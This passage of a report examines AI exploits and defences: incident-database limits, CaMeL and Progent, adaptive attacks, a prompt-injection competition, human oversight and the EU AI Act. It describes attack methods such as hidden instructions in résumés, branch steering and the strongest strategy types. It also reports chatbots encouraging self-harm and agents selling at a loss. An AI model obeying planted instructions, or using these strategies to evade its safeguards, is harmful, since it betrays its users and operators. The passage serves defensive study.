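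Location affects the numbers too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in another database, AIAAIC, were in the US and 5.9% in China. That gap is weak evidence that AI goes wrong more often in the US, since a contributor who reads English-language news will mostly find American cases.

Even an accurate count of database entries can mislead, because one entry may cover many people. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Mengesha and colleagues therefore treat database counts as a lower limit on harm. An analyst also needs to know how many people use a system to tell whether it has become more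 dangerous, and companies seldom publish that. If reports of chatbot exploits double while the number of chatbots triples, the average chatbot may have become safer.

Databases are particularly poor at separating exploits from other harm. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) points out that a security incident has an attacker while an unethical use of AI does not, yet few databases cover security and most rely on press articles. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classed 81 of 133 AIID incidents from 2025 (61%) as misuse. That category includes prompt injection and jailbreaks, but also deepfakes and disinformation, which people can often make with tools that work as intended. The share of exploits could therefore be far below 61%.

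Incident records often omit causes and motives. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions an AIID entry that attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks to "distributional bias". The entry dates from 2016 and appears to concern Tay. If so, the label leaves out the users who had organised to corrupt the chatbot. The OECD's monitor classes the Project Vend losses as realised economic harm to a business but has no field for motive, so a search for financial losses would return thefts together with this case, in which reporters had been invited to test a vending machine.

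Some researchers avoid these problems by measuring exploits directly. Schröder's group recorded Uber's prices and found strange surges on routes that no news report had mentioned, and Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of planted instructions on pages that few people had reason to inspect. Both methods work only where the exploit leaves public traces, so they can't detect one that happens in a private conversation with a shop's chatbot.

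New reporting laws will reveal little about such conversations. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems but doesn't generally require them to be made public. California's law applies to a few leading AI developers and covers severe events such as security breaches and loss of control. Neither set of reports would include a customer who persuades a small shop's chatbot to give them £20 every week.

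## What the cases imply for design and human oversight

Because quiet exploits rarely become public, most operators have to plan their defences without knowing how often people exploit their systems. They can try to make the AI model harder to fool, limit what it can do once fooled, or have a person check its actions. None of these works against all six weaknesses, and most make the system less useful to honest users.

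### Limits enforced in code

A customer may use flattery, forged documents or prompt injection to talk a shop's agent into almost any price, but the sale still won't go through if the checkout software refuses every sale below a set price. The British shop had some protection of this kind, since its checkout rejected the code that its chatbot had made up.

A limit on the loss from each deal also lets an operator work out roughly how much it could lose:

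expected loss = *N* × *r* × *L*

Here *N* is the number of deals, *r* is the share that somebody exploits, and *L* is the largest loss a single deal can cause. The real loss will usually be lower, because many exploited deals lose less than the maximum.

Suppose a shop's agent makes 10,000 deals a month and the worst possible deal loses $200. The table compares exploit rates of 0.5%, which is how often GPT-5 sold coffee beans at a loss, and 20%.

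| Largest loss per deal | 0.5% exploited | 20% exploited |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (no limit) | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| $5 | $250 | $10,000 |
| $0 (no sale below cost) | $0 | $0 |

The higher rate is realistic once a trick becomes known, because customers will repeat it and tell others. A limit on each deal doesn't prevent that. The shop could also limit its total losses to $100 a day, which would hold them to $3,000 a month however many people knew the trick. But a few people could use up that allowance every morning, leaving honest customers without discounts for the rest of the day.

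The strictest limit isn't always the cheapest. Suppose the shop sells 300 leftover sandwiches a month for $2 each just before closing, although they cost the shop $4 each. If it can't sell below cost, it has to throw them away and loses another $600. That is more than the $250 it could lose with the $5 limit if customers exploit 0.5% of deals. The ban on selling below cost is better only when customers exploit more than 1.2% of deals.

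In security engineering, a reference monitor is software that checks actions against fixed rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) restates three requirements for it that date from 1972. It must check every action, be impossible to tamper with, and be small enough for people to verify. A shop can easily fail the first requirement. A minimum price for goods would not have stopped the agent that sold $50 of store credit for $1. Claudius's refunds tripled after its AI manager began to restrict discounts.

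Such rules are harder to write for a general assistant, which may need to read email, edit files and send money. Progent, a 2025 system, uses a language model to write rules for each task about which tools the agent may use, and ordinary software enforces them. Narisetty's group tested Progent with a small open model on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted instructions. They also wrote an adaptive attack to persuade the rule-writing model to permit harmful actions.

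| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, possibly because wording that was less likely to be flagged by the rule-writing model was also less forceful. The researchers tried only one such attack, and they work for a company that builds security tools on this approach. Progent also made the agent much less useful and required about 15 times as many language-model calls. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test with agents that run computer commands, an adapted version of Progent cut usefulness by 64% to 75% with three of four models and didn't measurably reduce attacks.

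### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two language models so that the one that decides what to do never reads untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the December bill saved in a file:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the file, finds the amount and the payee, and sends the money.
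2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the file, a second model reads the file and returns the answer. This model is quarantined, which means that it can't use tools or change the program.
4. The interpreter labels each answer with where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before an action with consequences, such as a payment, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules. It can block the action or ask the user to approve it.

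If the bill contains a hidden instruction to email the user's contacts, the quarantined model may follow it, but the program has no step that sends an email. The model could still return a false account number, so the system also needs labels and rules, such as a rule that allows payments only to payees the user has named.

The design adapts privilege separation, an older idea from operating systems. A small trusted program keeps the sensitive powers, and the parts that deal with outsiders can use them only through a narrow interface. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) argues that the design gives a guarantee that detectors and extra training can't, because no text in the data can replace the planning model's task.

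Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kind it guards against succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Its developers also demonstrated two ways to leak information indirectly despite the labels.

CaMeL protects people whose agents read hostile web pages or emails. It treats the user's own request as trusted, so it would not have helped the Chevrolet dealer, whose attacker was the user. It also does not stop a planted page from producing a false summary, which is outside its design goals, so it does little to protect someone who asks a chatbot where to buy a Russell & Bromley handbag.

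The usefulness figures also come from tasks that suit the design. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan based on what it finds. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and that include helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL and other systems that depend on an initial plan were much less useful on these tasks. Li and colleagues judged almost all of the ten defences they tested to be either insecure or too restrictive for real use.

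One way around this is to plan for more possibilities. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner still never sees the screen, so its program has to include branches for anything that might appear there. An average program contained about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

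Attackers also gained a new option, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A fake cookie notice in an advertisement could make the quarantined model misread the screen and send the program down the wrong branch. The agent takes only steps that the planner wrote, but it may click on the attacker's link while following them.

Partial copies of CaMeL may give much less protection than the full design. *INFUSE* tested a version that kept CaMeL's central principle but implemented it as a simple check on commands, and attacks succeeded about as often as before. The paper says this result doesn't apply to every version of CaMeL.

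### Training against known attacks

Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in data, or train a separate filter to recognise them. This leaves the agent free to change its plans, and it seems to work well as long as attackers use familiar methods. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences of various types, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences over 90% of the time.

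In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an attack, received a score for how close the attack came to succeeding, and used the score to improve the next one. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, these adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for attacks from a fixed list. Three of the four filters they tested let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. In *INFUSE*, by contrast, Meta SecAlign was the only one of the three added defences that measurably reduced attacks.

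The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of problems, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A developer who tests a new defence only with software may therefore miss attacks that people would find.

Training on old attacks fails because attackers deliberately look for whatever the training left out. Nasr and colleagues say that, for image classifiers, only training that keeps generating new attacks has produced meaningful resistance, and only to the kinds of attack it generates. The Go researchers trained a program in a similar way for nine rounds, and it still lost many games to new versions of the ring attack.

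Even a low success rate can be a problem if an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the attacker would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The lower observed figure for a hundred attempts suggests that some of the situations resisted almost every attempt, while others were much easier to exploit.

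Blocking a customer who repeatedly attacks a system does little against indirect prompt injection, because an attacker can send a different email to each of a hundred people, which spreads the attempts across their accounts.

Filters are easy to add and still useful against unsophisticated attacks, but they can also block honest users' material when it resembles an attack. In the AgentDyn tests, two filters distinguished helpful instructions from malicious ones so poorly that the agents completed almost no tasks.

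### What a public competition revealed

Developers can learn about new attacks by paying people to find them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

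The attempts succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%), and every model failed at least some of the time. The table gives the rates for five models and the average number of attempts per success.

| Model | Successful attempts | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 77 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 |

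The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. No attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, while attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models weren't clearly safer overall, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

The participants had advantages that most attackers lack. They saw the conversation before writing their attacks and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked for the companies' usual filters to be off. Dziemian's group therefore treats the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The models tested were also from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. When the researchers replayed a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

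The researchers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 types of strategy. The most successful type was imitating the model's own reasoning, followed by telling the model to stop thinking critically, and then by promising rewards or threatening punishment. These three types succeeded 4.0% to 4.3% of the time, only slightly more often than the average attempt. The strategies that worked best also mostly differed between settings. Blocking the most successful type would therefore leave many others.

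One attack template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. An operator who tests a system only with attacks that worked on a weak model may therefore greatly overestimate its security.

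The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to British and American government institutes. Unlike limits and filters, a competition puts no restrictions on honest users. But training models only on last year's winning attacks would leave developers with the same problem, so the organisers plan to repeat the competition with new scenarios.

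### Secret rules and published ones

Operators often try to prevent exploits by keeping their rules secret. Security engineers have long doubted this approach and assume that attackers know how a system works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence called MELON, which runs an agent a second time with a different, hidden task. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, it is probably following an instruction in something it read. Attacks still succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know about the hidden task, and 95% when they knew how MELON worked.

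Secrecy works better when the secret is easy to replace. ICML's organisers could disclose their trap for reviewers because each paper had its own random phrases. Tax authorities similarly publish the tax rules but don't say whose returns they will inspect.

Operators can safely publish a rule if knowing it doesn't help anyone break it. A customer who learns a shop's minimum price still can't pay less. But a pupil who knows the weights in an essay-marking program can gain marks by using rare words. Keeping the weights secret gives the school some time, but pupils can still find weaknesses by experimenting, as the Edgenuity pupils did with the keyword trick. A school that would be embarrassed to publish its marking rules probably needs better ways to measure the quality of an essay.

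Honest people need some information to use a system and challenge its mistakes. The EU's disclosure rules for platform work, which cover the main factors but not the exact formula, are a reasonable compromise.

### What approving single actions can catch

Some systems require a person to approve an agent's actions before it carries them out. This works best when a bad action is rare, large and obviously wrong. Anyone reviewing Claudius's orders could have questioned the purchase of a PlayStation 5 for a snack shop. A person may also know something the agent has overlooked, as when an employee told Claudius about the law on onion futures.

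A reviewer who sees one action at a time can't easily recognise an exploit made up of many ordinary actions, because a single driver going offline or a single $5 discount looks normal. A reviewer also won't stop an action based on a convincing lie unless they can check the claim. Someone who had never met the board might have accepted Katherine Long's forged minutes as readily as the AI manager did.

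The number of requests matters too, because 400 approvals a day at one minute each take six hours and 40 minutes. The shop could send only discounts above $50 to the reviewer, but a customer who learned this could ask for $49 discounts instead. Two hundred of those would cost the shop $9,800 without the reviewer seeing any. To prevent this, the software would also have to track each customer's total.

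*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews why people miss problems even when they check an agent's work. After many routine approvals, people stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own opinion. And an agent produces plans, messages and records of its actions faster than a person can read them.

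This gets worse as the agent improves. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators lose the skills they need to take over, because the machine normally does the work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, giving them regular practice at the task itself, and adding pauses that make them think before they approve. Their review offers stronger evidence of the problem than of these remedies working with AI agents.

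An attacker could also choose the moment when a reviewer is least careful. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated people who rely more on an AI system after it has been right and less after it has made mistakes. In the simulation, frequent attacks could do less harm than a few well-timed ones, because obvious errors made people stop trusting the system. No real people took part, so the finding depends on whether the model of trust is accurate.

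A human reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the agent to be of much use. If the reviewer sees only the agent's argument for a discount, the customer who persuaded the agent may persuade the reviewer too. Claudius made better offers when it had to look up an item's price before quoting one, and a reviewer would benefit from seeing the same figure.

### Users who did not notice a compromised agent

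The user is often the only person who could notice an attack, but is busy with something else. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 303 people on a platform called HAT-Lab. Each participant did three realistic tasks with an AI agent that the researchers had compromised. In one, the participant acted as a hiring manager while a hidden note in a résumé influenced the agent's ranking of the candidates. In another, the agent had received false information about a patient and skewed its medical report.

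The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder with every reply | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts the task | 25.0% |

The overall rate was 14.1%, and far fewer people could say what had gone wrong. That share is 2.7% in the paper's summary, but a later passage seems to give 2.7% only for people who saw the notice at the start, and 17.2% for those who got the interrupting alert. The group sizes also differ between the text and the tables, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even with the strongest warning, though, most people noticed nothing.

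Many participants said they had concentrated on finishing the task. Some checked the first few results and trusted the rest. Participants who were confident they could spot problems with AI were no better at it than the others. Participants rated the medical task the most dangerous, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

The interrupting alert helped much more when people could easily check the result. With web searches, the share who noticed rose from 9.8% to 50%, but with travel bookings it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. A person can open a cited web page in seconds, but checking a price means searching for the trip again. Operators could make the alert more useful by showing the original source or a comparable price beside it.

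The alert appeared when the agent produced suspicious output. Outside the laboratory, an operator would first need software that recognises such output, and attackers learn to evade that software. Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, and some said the alerts had made them feel safer.

Li and colleagues also report that technical experts noticed less than other users, which they call the "Expert's Paradox", but the evidence is thin. With the notice at the start, 6.8% of experts and 9.6% of others noticed something, or about five out of 69 and 11 out of 114. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that an operator shouldn't rely on technical training alone to protect its staff.

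### What the EU's AI Act requires

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act, which cover human oversight and robustness, apply to high-risk systems. These include many that mark students' work, screen job applicants or allocate work based on people's behaviour. The vending machine and the car dealer's chatbot would generally not be covered, and self-driving cars come mainly under separate vehicle rules.

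Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risks and the system's degree of independence. They must enable the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
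- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule is sensible if the two people actually work separately.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make it as resilient as possible to errors that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. They must also protect it against unauthorised third parties who try to exploit its weaknesses, with measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. It is less clear how this protection applies to a student who pads her essay, since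 the school has authorised her to submit it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as those in education and employment. The later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

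The Act names automation bias, which many company policies do not. But Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules do little to address whether a person can realistically meet their requirements. For example, a school could let a teacher override any automated mark but give them 500 essays to check in an afternoon. To test whether the oversight is effective, the school could add some essays with known marking errors and count how many the teacher catches. A similar test with essays written to fool the marking program would help to check the program's robustness.

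### Monitoring users and letting them object

Operators can also look for exploits by monitoring users. This can reveal patterns that reviewers miss when they approve actions one at a time, such as one customer collecting 200 small discounts. But customers tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and family problems, so an operator that keeps and searches every conversation intrudes on the privacy of many people who aren't exploiting anything.

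A company can often detect abuse by monitoring transactions. The shop, for example, doesn't need to read anyone's messages to see that one account has received $9,800 in discounts. Monitoring is harder to justify when it extends to people's movements or private conversations. To catch the Chicago drivers by monitoring their movements, Amazon would have had to track all its honest drivers more closely too.

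Even an accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people if exploits are rare. Suppose 100 of a shop's 100,000 customers are exploiting it, and the monitor flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 exploiters and 999 honest customers, so only about 8% of the people it flags have done anything wrong. If the shop closes all these accounts automatically, it punishes about 11 honest customers for each exploiter. If it only delays their next refund until somebody has checked it, the honest customers wait an extra day or two.

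EU data protection law limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can generally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation for many high-risk decisions. These rights matter most when the penalty is serious, such as failing a student for cheating or cutting off a courier's income.

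An explanation can also help others exploit the system by revealing what the monitor checks. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the facts of the case without the exact threshold. For example, if a courier is told that the app recorded her phone in two places at once, she can show that she had just replaced it. The same explanation would tell a dishonest courier little that he couldn't have guessed.

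The person who hears the objection also needs enough time and authority to reverse the decision. Since people tend to agree with a machine's verdict if they see it first, the operator could show the reviewer the evidence before the verdict. The operator should count how often reviewers change decisions. If they almost never do, the monitor may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving its decisions without really checking them. The operator can find out which by giving a sample of those cases to people who don't know what the monitor decided.
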